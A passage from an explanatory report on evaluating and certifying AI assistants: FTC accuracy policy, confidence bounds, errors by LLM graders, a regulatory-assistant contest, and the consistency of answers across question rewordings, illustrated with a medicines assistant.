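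The FTC did not have to decide how accurate such a tool should be, because Workado had advertised a figure. A company that advertises no figure is harder to challenge in this way. In Europe, providers of high-risk systems will not be able to avoid giving one, because Article 15(3) will require them to declare their systems' accuracy levels.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that republishes articles by law firms, the FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to give the best output it can, and that most of them rely on the output without checking it. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other goal without saying so may therefore be deceiving them. The FTC also argues that federal law would override state laws that require such steering.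 The statement would not have the force of law, but it would show how the FTC intends to use its existing powers.

The commentary objects that a language model has no natural, accurate state for developers to steer it away from. A model predicts likely text, and developers make it more reliable through further training and instructions, which are themselves forms of steering. The commentary also argues that many questions have no single best answer. Its writers asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and got different lists, none of them wrong. They add that reducing bias can improve accuracy, as it did for face recognition systems trained mainly on images of white men.

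These objections are strongest for advice and opinion. An assessor can say which answer to the question about ibuprofen and warfarin is right, and a company that secretly trained its assistant to play down the bleeding risk would fit the FTC's theory well. But the proposed statement excuses hallucinations, the false statements that models make unintentionally, as technological limitations. The commentary replies that developers partly control these errors, because they decide when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty. If the FTC adopts the statement as proposed, it would probably not cover an assistant that misses the danger only when a user writes "nurofen", unless someone designed the assistant to do so or the company made a false claim about its accuracy.

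## What a test score shows about questions not tested

However a pass mark is set, the score compared with it comes from a limited number of questions. The medicines assistant would have scored slightly differently on another 500 questions or with another grader. Both errors exist even if nobody rewords a question, and an assessor can estimate the size of each.

### Luck in the choice of questions

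Suppose the assessor draws the 500 questions at random from all those the public might ask, and the assistant would answer a share *p* of that larger collection correctly. Each draw is then like tossing a weighted coin that lands on "right" with probability *p*. The number of right answers, *X*, follows the binomial distribution:

P(*X* = *k*) = C(500, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(500 − *k*)

Here C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 500 answers are right. Over many such tests, the scores average *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500). If *p* is 90%, the standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, so most scores will fall between 87% and 93%.

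The assessor uses the score to estimate *p*, the tool's true accuracy. The lower confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a score at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. For 450 right answers out of 500, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that true accuracy is at least about 87.5%, but not that it is at least 90%. Claiming 90% would take about 462 right answers, a score of 92.4%. With 2,000 questions, a score of about 91.1% would be enough, because four times as many questions roughly halve the gap between the score and the bound.

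The table compares two rules for the 500-question test. One requires a score of 90%, and the other requires the lower bound to reach 90%.

| True accuracy | Chance of at least 450 right | Chance of at least 462 right |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.5% | below 0.1% |
| 88% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 54% | 4% |
| 92% | 95% | 41% |
| 94% | above 99.9% | 94% |

Under the 450 rule, an assistant with a true accuracy of 88% passes about one time in ten. The 462 rule almost eliminates such passes, but it also fails most assistants with a true accuracy of 92%, which are better than the mark requires. A company would need an assistant with a true accuracy of about 94% to be fairly confident of passing. The planners of the IDx-DR trial allowed for this by setting the thresholds for success below the performance they hoped to find.

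The share of certificates that go to substandard assistants also depends on how many of the assistants submitted are substandard. Suppose 1,000 companies submit assistants with a true accuracy of 88% and 100 submit assistants with 92%. Under the 450 rule, about 93 of the weaker assistants and 95 of the better ones pass, so nearly half the certificates go to substandard assistants.

The method used to calculate a confidence bound matters for small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong answers. For 450 correct answers out of 500, it gives a lower bound of 87.6%, almost the same as the exact binomial calculation. Bootstrapping, which FIDO uses in its biometric tests, produced intervals that were too narrow in nearly all of the simulations,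 although FIDO's data are structured differently, with many attempts per person. Many developers report no interval at all. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which found that only 16% of the papers reported any statistics.

### Repeated attempts

A company whose assistant has a true accuracy of 88% can improve its chance of passing by taking the test more than once. Its chance of failing any one test is about 0.907. If it takes three independent tests and may submit the best result, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.907³, or about one in four. A company that tries ten equally good versions, each on fresh questions, will have at least one pass more than 60% of the time. Someone who sees only the best score cannot know about the other attempts.

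An assessor can prevent this by registering every test before it starts and counting all the results, or by raising the pass mark to allow for the extra attempts. With three attempts, the assistant would need about 465 right answers in at least one to support a true accuracy of 90% with the same confidence.

An unchanged assistant that retakes the test on the same 500 questions would get nearly the same score each time, so luck would help it less than if the questions were new. But if the company finds out which answers were wrong, it can correct those and leave similar errors elsewhere. The score would then rise by more than the assistant's accuracy on other questions.

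### Tests that allow no failures

For the most dangerous questions, an assessor may want to see no mistakes at all. The mathematics is then simple. An assistant with true accuracy *p* gets *n* independent questions right with probability *p*^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least *p*, the test must be long enough that an assistant at exactly that level would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

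*p*^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*)

The inequality turns round because ln(*p*) is negative.

| Accuracy to support | Faultless answers needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below a given level takes about 3 divided by that rate in test questions, all answered correctly. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 questions. A perfect score on a small test is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate. IDx-DR detected all 16 patients with the most advanced eye disease, which supports only the claim that its sensitivity for that group is at least about 83%.

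The rule can also fail good products. An assistant that is right 99.9% of the time would still make at least one mistake in 299 questions about a quarter of the time. The assessor could allow one mistake and lengthen the test to 473 questions, which would support the same claim of 99% accuracy. But the assessor must not keep the test at 299 questions and allow a mistake after seeing it.

The same arithmetic applies to a rule that the assistant must warn about at least 98% of 300 dangerous combinations. An assistant that warns about 294 of them passes, but the result only supports a true rate of at least about 96%. To support a true rate of at least 98%, the assistant could miss only one of the 300.

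All these figures assume the questions are independent. Ten questions about each of 30 medicines provide less information than 300 unrelated questions, because misreading one leaflet could make ten answers wrong. Several phrasings of one question are not independent either, so they do not count as separate questions.

### The test set and the questions it stands for

So far, "true accuracy" has meant accuracy on all the questions the public might ask. An assessor could also use the term to mean accuracy on the 500 test questions alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two in AI 800-3, its 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation. According to the summary in NIST's *New Report*, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions.

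Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy differ in their uncertainty. Suppose the assistant always answers 440 of the 500 questions correctly, always gets 40 wrong, and is right half the time on the remaining 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. Only the 20 unstable questions can make a single run's score differ from this, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. For generalized accuracy, the standard deviation is 1.3 points, because a different sample of questions might have included more or fewer that the assistant cannot answer.

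Running all 500 questions 100 times would measure benchmark accuracy almost perfectly, but the standard deviation for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents, would fall only from 1.34 to 1.27 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test, and only adding more questions can reduce it. NIST likewise notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set.

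AI 800-3 also shows how to separate these sources of variation with generalized linear mixed models. These models estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system, and use both to predict whether an answer will be right. NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Average scores were nearly the same, about 83%, for two groups of tasks: word problems about simple tables and questions about logical fallacies. The language models were more consistent on the word problems than on the logical fallacies when they answered the same question again, but their results differed more from one word problem to another. The method often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

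No statistical model can make up for test questions drawn from the wrong population. Suppose the assessor writes all 500 questions about well-known medicines, on which the assistant is 90% accurate. If a fifth of the public's questions concern rarer medicines and the assistant gets only 60% of those right, its accuracy on all the public's questions is 84%. The lower bound of 87.5% would be correct for well-known medicines but too high for the public's questions overall. The random draws under China's standard support claims about the question bank, but not about whether the bank resembles what people type.

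### Errors by the grader

The binomial calculation also assumes that every mark is correct. People can mark a few hundred answers carefully, but larger tests usually rely on software. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes automated evaluations, which often use a language model as grader, as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI.

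A grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors change the expected score:

expected score = true accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − true accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 86%, and the grader accepts 99% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. The expected score is 0.86 × 0.99 + 0.14 × 0.35, or 90%. This assistant would pass the 500-question test about one time in 200 with perfect grading, but more than half the time with this grader. A longer test would not help, because the score would tend to get closer to 90%.

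The grader's weakness is easy to miss because it agrees with a perfect human marker on 94% of answers. Wrong answers are rare, like melanoma in the earlier example, and the grader handles right answers well. In Arawjo's simulations, researchers found fewer false differences between systems when human and model graders agreed more closely on right-or-wrong marks, but they still found some. On five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers usually call "almost perfect".

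If the assessor knows the two error rates, the formula can be solved for true accuracy:

true accuracy = (score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

In the example, the corrected score is (0.90 − 0.35) / (0.99 − 0.35), or about 86%. The assessor must estimate the error rates from a set of answers that people also mark, so the corrected score is less certain than the raw score appears to be. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test and the human-marked set.

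### A pass mark adjusted for the grader

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea directly to certification. Its procedure leaves the score unchanged and moves the pass mark. It uses the error rate, so a pass mark of 90% becomes a limit of 10% on wrong answers.

People mark a small sample of the tool's answers, and the grader marks the same ones. Suppose the people find 100 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the grader flags 13 of the wrong answers (65%) and 1 of the right ones (1%). If the limit is 10% wrong answers, a tool exactly at the limit would have 7.4% of its answers flagged (0.10 × 65% + 0.90 × 1%). A limit of 10% on flagged answers would therefore be too generous, because the grader misses 35% of the wrong answers.

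The assessor then lowers the 7.4% to allow for chance, using this critical value:

*c* = *a*′ − 1.645 × √[ *a*′(1 − *a*′)/*n* + *a*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *a*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ ]

In this formula, *a* is the original limit (10%) and *a*′ is the translated one (7.4%). The grader flags a share *t* of wrong answers and a share *f* of right ones. The main test contains *n* answers, and the human-marked sample contains *m*₁ wrong answers and *m*₀ right ones. The three terms under the square root account for chance variation in the main test and in the estimates of *t* and *f*. The factor 1.645 sets a 5% risk of certifying a tool that is exactly at the limit.

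If the grader marks 5,000 further answers, the critical value *c* is about 5.0%. The assistant with a true accuracy of 86% would have about 10% of its answers flagged, so it would correctly fail. The uncertainty comes mostly from the human-marked sample. Unlimited machine-graded answers would raise *c* only to 5.1%, while ten times as many human marks would raise it to 6.5%.

Sometimes the assessor would do better to drop the model grader and rely on the human marks alone. Feng and colleagues derive a formula for when this is so. If an assistant's true accuracy is 95%, the pass mark is 90% and the grader wrongly flags 1% of right answers, the grader must catch about 85% of wrong answers to add anything to the human marks. The grader in the example catches 65%. The problem is worse with a good assistant, because it produces few wrong answers on which to check the grader.

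Feng and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data, on two small language models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and on the safety of replies from a third model, Alpaca-7B. The graders were versions of Meta's Llama. In these experiments, the procedure kept wrongful certification to about 5%. With a reliable grader, it certified good tools considerably more often than a test on human marks alone, but with a poor grader it could do worse. It always did worse than an ideal version that knew the grader's error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap".

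The models in these experiments are weak by current standards. This matters little for the mathematics, but the results provide little evidence about how reliable today's graders are. Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as holding for finite samples, yet the theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the method may be inaccurate with very small calibration sets or rare failures. In the example, the estimate of *f* is based on a single wrongly flagged answer, so a careful assessor would want a larger sample.

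An alternative method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better in the same experiments. In its simplest form, it subtracts the difference between the grader's and people's acceptance rates on the human-marked sample from the main score. In the example, people accepted 100 of 120 answers (83.3%) and the grader accepted 106 (88.3%), so a main score of 90% becomes 85%. Arawjo recommends this method, with at least 15 human-marked answers chosen at random.

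Calibrating a grader once and using the same error rates for every applicant is risky, because a grader's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality as the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1, so that 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, shared error rates made the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. An assessor therefore needs human marks for each product, at least until there is evidence that the grader's error rates are similar across products.

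### Repeated grading in the regenold challenge

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a contest, held in the summer of 2026, between assistants that answer questions about the EU's AI Act. The company regenold organised and paid for it. Five specialised assistants, four from companies and one from a university laboratory, competed with three general-purpose baselines on 110 unseen, open-ended questions.

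Experts wrote up to five criteria for each answer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded every answer against them three times. On the version of the test with a single question and answer, Ansvar AI's assistant met all the criteria for an average of 90.3% of the questions, ranging from 90.0% to 90.9% across the three gradings. The next three systems, including two baselines, scored between 89.1% and 89.4%.

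The narrow range reflects only how much the grader's marks varied between rounds. All three rounds marked the same answers, so the range does not show how much scores would vary if the assistants answered again or were asked different questions. If the 110 questions were a random sample, 99 right answers would only support a claim that true accuracy is at least about 84%. The four best systems differed by little more than one question, which is too little to rank them on this measure.

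Repeated grading also cannot reveal an error that the grader makes every time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 marks and found that some graders consistently favour some systems. Adding questions or running the same grader more times cannot remove this error. The problem was serious when graders rated answers on a numerical scale and almost disappeared when they chose the better of two answers. Anand did not test pass-or-fail criteria like regenold's. In the same study, repeated gradings at first appeared almost perfectly consistent because the software was returning stored copies of earlier replies. Regenold's grader sometimes changed its verdict, so stored copies cannot explain all of its consistency.

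To check for consistent errors, a person reviewed 50 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with all of them. In two cases the grader's three verdicts had split two to one, and the one drawn for review happened to match the majority. If the minority verdict had been drawn both times, the person would have agreed with 48 of the 50.

This is encouraging, but the sample had only 50 verdicts, and 26 of them were chosen because the grader had consistently failed an answer or changed its verdict. The other 24 were drawn at random from all verdicts, and 14 of those concerned tone. The remaining ten, on correctness, were the main chance to catch the grader accepting a wrong answer. Few of those ten answers were probably wrong, so a grader that accepted 35% of wrong answers could easily pass this check.

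Virgolin and colleagues note that an answer can meet every criterion and still contain an invented claim that goes unnoticed. For example, the medicines assistant could warn about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, as the criterion requires, and then recommend a dangerous alternative.

Human marks can be disputed too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. They largely agreed on ten but disagreed on answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a case the marking rules did not cover. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. None of the 26 language models that marked the same answers followed the third examiner's stricter reading. Calibrating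 against the majority would have made the models look accurate and hidden the dispute. An assessor of the medicines assistant would have to decide before the test whether "avoid taking these together" counts as right if it omits the advice to ask a pharmacist.

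## Accuracy and consistency as separate properties

The wording of questions adds uncertainty to a test result, as do the choice of questions and the grader. A test that phrases each question in several ways measures both how often the answers are right and how much they depend on the phrasing. Two tools can have the same mean accuracy but differ greatly in how much their answers depend on phrasing.

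### Four kinds of variation

An answer should change only when the meaning of the question changes. It can also change because the model's output varies between runs, the layout or order of the input is different, or the user chose other words.

| What changes | Example for the medicines assistant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same user sends "Can I take ibuprofen while I am taking warfarin?" twice | Same |
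| Layout or order | The software supplies the two leaflets in the opposite order | Same |
| Wording only | "on warfarin, back is killing me, nurofen ok?" | Same |
| Meaning | "I no longer take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen?" | Different |

A tool can answer consistently when a question is repeated but change its answer when the question is presented differently. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave 20 models 1,700 multiple-choice exam questions. They asked each question eight times in its original form and once in each of eight orders of the answer options. One model, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, always picked the same option when nothing changed, but of the questions it first got right, it got 23.2% wrong at least once when the order changed. GLM-5.3-Flash got 42.1% of its initially correct questions wrong at least once through repetition alone,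 and reordering added only 5.9 percentage points. A tester who sees an answer change after a rewording therefore needs to run the original question repeatedly before attributing the change to the wording.

Researchers do not agree on the terms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" for repeated runs of one task and "robustness" for changed conditions, with separate measures for reformatted data and for reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. In this report, "consistency" always refers to different phrasings of one question.

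Confusing a rewording with a change of meaning is a more serious mistake, and a tester using AESIA's random word replacements could make it. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) groups negations with typing errors and synonyms as "lexical" perturbations. Misspelling "diabetes" in a patient's notes doesn't change the meaning, but adding "does not have" reverses it. Changing a number can matter just as much. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), changing a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg raises the correct loading dose of heparin, another blood thinner, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Software that scores the similarity of two texts is a poor safeguard, since *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) warns that such scores often miss differences in negation, timing and severity.

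### The measures

Suppose a test battery has *N* questions in *K* phrasings each. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the tool answers question *i* correctly in phrasing *j*, and 0 if it does not. Mean accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct:

mean accuracy = Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ / (*N* × *K*)

All-phrasings accuracy counts a question only if the tool answers it correctly in every phrasing:

all-phrasings accuracy = Σᵢ minⱼ(*x*ᵢⱼ) / *N*

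The minimum is 1 if all *K* answers are right and 0 if any of them is wrong. Adding phrasings can lower this figure but never raise it, so it means little unless the tester also states *K*.

Two further measures apply when the phrasings follow a pattern, for example when phrasing 1 of every question is formal and phrasing 10 is full of typing errors. The tester first calculates accuracy for each style:

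*a*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ / *N*

worst-phrasing accuracy = minⱼ(*a*ⱼ)

spread = maxⱼ(*a*ⱼ) − minⱼ(*a*ⱼ)

If the phrasings follow no pattern, the tester can still take the worst phrasing of each question separately, but that gives all-phrasings accuracy again. Testers cannot save effort by running only the phrasing that did worst on another product. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the worst phrasing often differed between models and was almost impossible to predict without running the model in question. The spread also needs a baseline, since scores can vary across ten identical runs too. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) recommends routinely reporting the difference between the best and worst scores across runs.

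The flip rate is the chance that two phrasings of the same question, picked at random, receive different marks. If the tool is right in *r*ᵢ of the *K* phrasings of question *i*, then:

flip rate = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ 2*r*ᵢ(*K* − *r*ᵢ) / (*K*(*K* − 1))

This formula compares marks and not the answers themselves, so it ignores a switch from one wrong answer to another.

### Tool A and Tool B

A test might ask 100 questions in ten phrasings each. Tool A answers 90 questions correctly in every phrasing. On each of the other ten questions, it gives the same wrong answer in every phrasing. Tool B answers every question correctly in nine phrasings and incorrectly in one. Each tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers. Tool B's mistakes may be spread evenly across the styles of phrasing, or they may all occur in one style.

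| Measure | Tool A | Tool B, failures scattered | Tool B, failures in one style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All-phrasings accuracy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-phrasing accuracy | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Spread | 0 points | 0 points | 100 points |
| Flip rate | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Tools A and B are the two extremes among tools with a mean accuracy of 90% over ten phrasings. Tool A's mistakes fall on as few questions as possible and Tool B's on as many as possible, so a real tool with the same mean could have any all-phrasings accuracy from 0% to 90%. A test with one phrasing per question cannot distinguish the two. If the tester picked the phrasings at random, Tool A would get exactly 90 questions right and Tool B would usually get between 84 and 96.

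The middle column shows that a spread of zero does not prove consistency. Similarly, when Song and colleagues reversed the order of the options for Jev 1.14, a commercial model built to choose between options, 409 of its choices changed. It lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, so its total rose by only 7 out of 1,700.

The term "flip rate" also needs a definition wherever it appears. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a flip when the tool answers the original wording correctly but most of its answers across the wordings are wrong. Tool B's flip rate is 0% by that definition, because most of its answers to every question are right. The paper also reports the share of questions whose answers receive different marks across the wordings, which is 100% for Tool B.

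### Repair by majority vote

A company could repair Tool B without knowing where it fails. The software would rewrite each incoming question in nine other ways, answer all ten versions and return the most common answer. Nine of the ten answers would be right, so accuracy would rise to 100%. Three versions would be enough, since at most one could be wrong. Tool A would stay at 90%, because when it gets a question wrong, it gets all ten versions wrong.

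Real tools are mixtures of the two. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had a mean accuracy of 89.7% on school mathematics problems. A majority vote over the wordings raised this to 93.6%, removing more than a third of the errors. On TruthfulQA's misconception questions, the vote raised accuracy only from 73.7% to 75.1%, removing about a twentieth of the errors, which mostly resembled Tool A's.

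A majority vote cannot produce a correct answer that the tool never gives. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examined 16 responses to each question and found the correct answer among them in only 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong. Asking several different models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Voting can also make a tool less accurate. If the tool answers a question correctly in four phrasings out of ten and gives the same wrong answer in the other six, the vote will always be wrong.

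### The case for ignoring consistency

A patient who asks one question once, in a phrasing equally likely to be any of the ten, has a 10% risk of a wrong answer with either tool. Among 1,000 such patients, about 100 will be misinformed. If the regulator's job is to limit harm, mean accuracy seems to measure what matters, and a consistency rule could increase harm. Suppose one assistant is right 92% of the time but its accuracy depends on the wording, while another answers the same 88% of questions correctly in any wording. A regulator that ranked them by all-phrasings accuracy might choose the second and accept 40 more wrong answers per 1,000.

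A consistent tool is not necessarily accurate, because a weak model can give the same wrong answer every time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation between consistency and accuracy of 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that users' phrasings are a random sample of those tested. It also assumes that only the number of wrong answers matters, not who receives them or whether anyone can prevent them.

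### When consistency matters

Testers rarely word their questions like a random sample of users would. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* notes that people with health questions are often tired or ill, and cites research suggesting that about 14% of health searches contain typing errors. Suppose an assistant answers every cleanly typed question correctly and every misspelt one incorrectly. It would score 100% on a test with clean questions, but if 14% of its users' questions were misspelt, it would answer only 86% of them correctly. Tool A would score 90% on both clean and misspelt questions.

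This argument does not apply if the tester samples both questions and phrasings from what users type, because mean accuracy then already reflects their habits. It also does not apply if the errors are unrelated to style, as with the scattered version of Tool B. When nobody knows how users will write, worst-phrasing accuracy gives some protection. If users write in any mix of the tested styles, and their style does not depend on what they ask, true accuracy on those questions cannot be lower than accuracy for the worst style.

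Tool A has a weakness like that of the assistant that did worse on rarer medicines. If the ten questions it gets wrong make up 30% of what people ask, 30% of its answers will be wrong, while the scattered version of Tool B will still be wrong about 10% of the time.

A second argument for consistency is that people tend to write in the same style each time they ask. Suppose one user in ten always writes in the style that Tool B cannot handle, perhaps because of dyslexia or because English is a second language. That user gets a wrong answer every time and the other nine never do, although the average risk is still 10%. A regulator has good reason to care about this, but only if the errors are linked to a style that is more common in a particular group of people. The tester can check this by comparing results for different groups of writers. Tool A could be just as unfair if the ten questions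 it gets wrong were all about pregnancy.

Fairness may also require that similar cases get similar answers. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's AI agent that receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. Treating customers in the same position differently could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) applies the same standard to courts, where different judges should decide similar cases alike. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), critics of automated decisions argue that an outcome is hard to justify if it depends on which of several equally defensible models an organisation happened to use. An outcome that depends on whether the applicant wrote "refund" or "money back" is at least as hard to justify.

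This reasoning is persuasive when a tool distributes something among people, such as refunds, grades or university places, especially when no single decision is clearly correct. It is much weaker for the medicines assistant, because wrong and dangerous advice harms a patient whether or not other patients receive the same advice.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that a tool that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to manage, because its developers can find those failures and either correct them or put guardrails around them. A company could block the ten questions Tool A gets wrong or send them to a pharmacist, and a certificate could list them as exclusions. A pharmacist supervising Tool A would need to check only its answers on those subjects, but with Tool B any answer might be wrong.

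The list covers only tested questions, however. If Tool A is also wrong on a tenth of several thousand untested questions, nobody knows which ones, unless the errors cluster in a recognisable subject such as doses for people with kidney disease. Users are also less likely to notice Tool A's errors, because it repeats its mistake when they rephrase a question, whereas Tool B may give conflicting answers that make them suspicious. In the study by Song and colleagues, when one of the six general-purpose models gave the same answer in all eight orders, that answer was still wrong about one time in five. Predictable errors are therefore an advantage when someone qualified acts on the list and either the range of questions is small or the errors cluster.

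How much consistency a tool needs also depends on how its answers are used. Rabanser and colleagues say that a tool that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to a person who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. Nobody reviews the medicines assistant's answers, and the patient may simply take the tablet. Rabanser and colleagues also note that varied answers can be an advantage in a tool that suggests ideas.

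### Tools that ignore the wording

A consistency requirement can lead developers to build tools that ignore differences that matter. Suppose the medicines assistant looked only for medicine names, including brand names, and gave a warning whenever it found both ibuprofen and warfarin. Every phrasing of the original question would get the right answer. But someone who asked about ibuprofen and added "I no longer take warfarin" would get the same warning, although it no longer applies. Similarly, a dosing tool that ignored weight would still give the 100 kg patient 1,500 units of heparin, half the correct dose. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), on risk assessment in criminal justice, likewise says that the benefits of consistent decisions must be weighed against the harm of ignoring morally relevant differences between people.

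Current models make this kind of mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not" or a similar expression to questions that models had answered correctly, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases on average, with Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%. Few people would ask such questions, so these rates are a poor guide to how often users would meet the problem. But in the open models examined, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in its original answer, so good knowledge of the facts did not prevent the mistake.

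A tester can detect this failure by pairing each question with an edited version that has a different correct answer, then calculating pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which both answers are right. A tool that gives the same answer to both questions in every pair has a pair accuracy of zero, because it can be right on at most one of them.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, used this measure on 28 models. They changed a detail such as the patient's age, pregnancy or kidney function so that a safety rule started or stopped applying. Mean accuracy was 63.6% on ordinary questions and 45.1% on questions with changed details. Some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty, since the two sets had different mixes of decision types. In a more direct comparison using 89 linked pairs, the models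 answered both questions correctly in only 20.0% of pairs on average, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%. Many models were less accurate at withdrawing a warning than at giving one. GPT-5.2 was right on 63.4% of the questions where the patient's details triggered a safety rule, but on only 42.6% of those where the details made the rule inapplicable. The models' explanations often mentioned the changed detail even when the final answer kept the old warning.

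## How much answers change when the wording changes

A prompt, the text that a model receives, usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and other material such as leaflets. Researchers have changed each of these parts to see how the answers change. A company fixes its instructions and layout before an assessor tests the product, but it cannot control how users write. A product's answers can change when users reword their questions but not when the company changes its instructions or layout, or the reverse.

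Early studies mostly changed the parts of a prompt that a company controls. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting and found that models' rankings depended on it, according to the summary in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions and found large differences in accuracy between versions. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Sees the Risk?* that averaging over a set of reworded instructions gave steadier scores than choosing one. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) changed the order of the answer options or the method of selecting an answer, and some models' rankings shifted by as many as eight places. These findings are mainly a reason for caution when comparing models, and are little help in predicting whether one product will answer differently when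 a user writes "nurofen".

### Benchmark questions in new words

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, covering science, general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They gave 34 models the original questions and the paraphrases, keeping the instructions and the order of the options the same.

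On average, a model chose the same option in all six wordings for about 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. It chose three or four different options for about 2% to 6% of questions. The average probably overstates the consistency of the models that work properly. Six of the 34 models scored about 24%, roughly what guessing among four options would achieve, and their scores on each benchmark were almost identical. They may have picked the same option number every time, which would count as perfect consistency.

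Lunardi and colleagues put together 1,000 versions of each benchmark, choosing one of the six wordings at random for every question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 models scored higher with the original wording than with the typical mixed version, five scored about the same, and one scored lower. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The models' rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. A buyer who only wants the best of several models could therefore rely on the original questions, but a certifier has to compare a score with a fixed pass mark, and the original wording produced scores that were too high for that purpose.

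It is less clear how much too generous, because these counts record only the direction of each change, not its size. The MMLU comparison used about 14,000 questions, enough to distinguish a fall of half a percentage point from chance.

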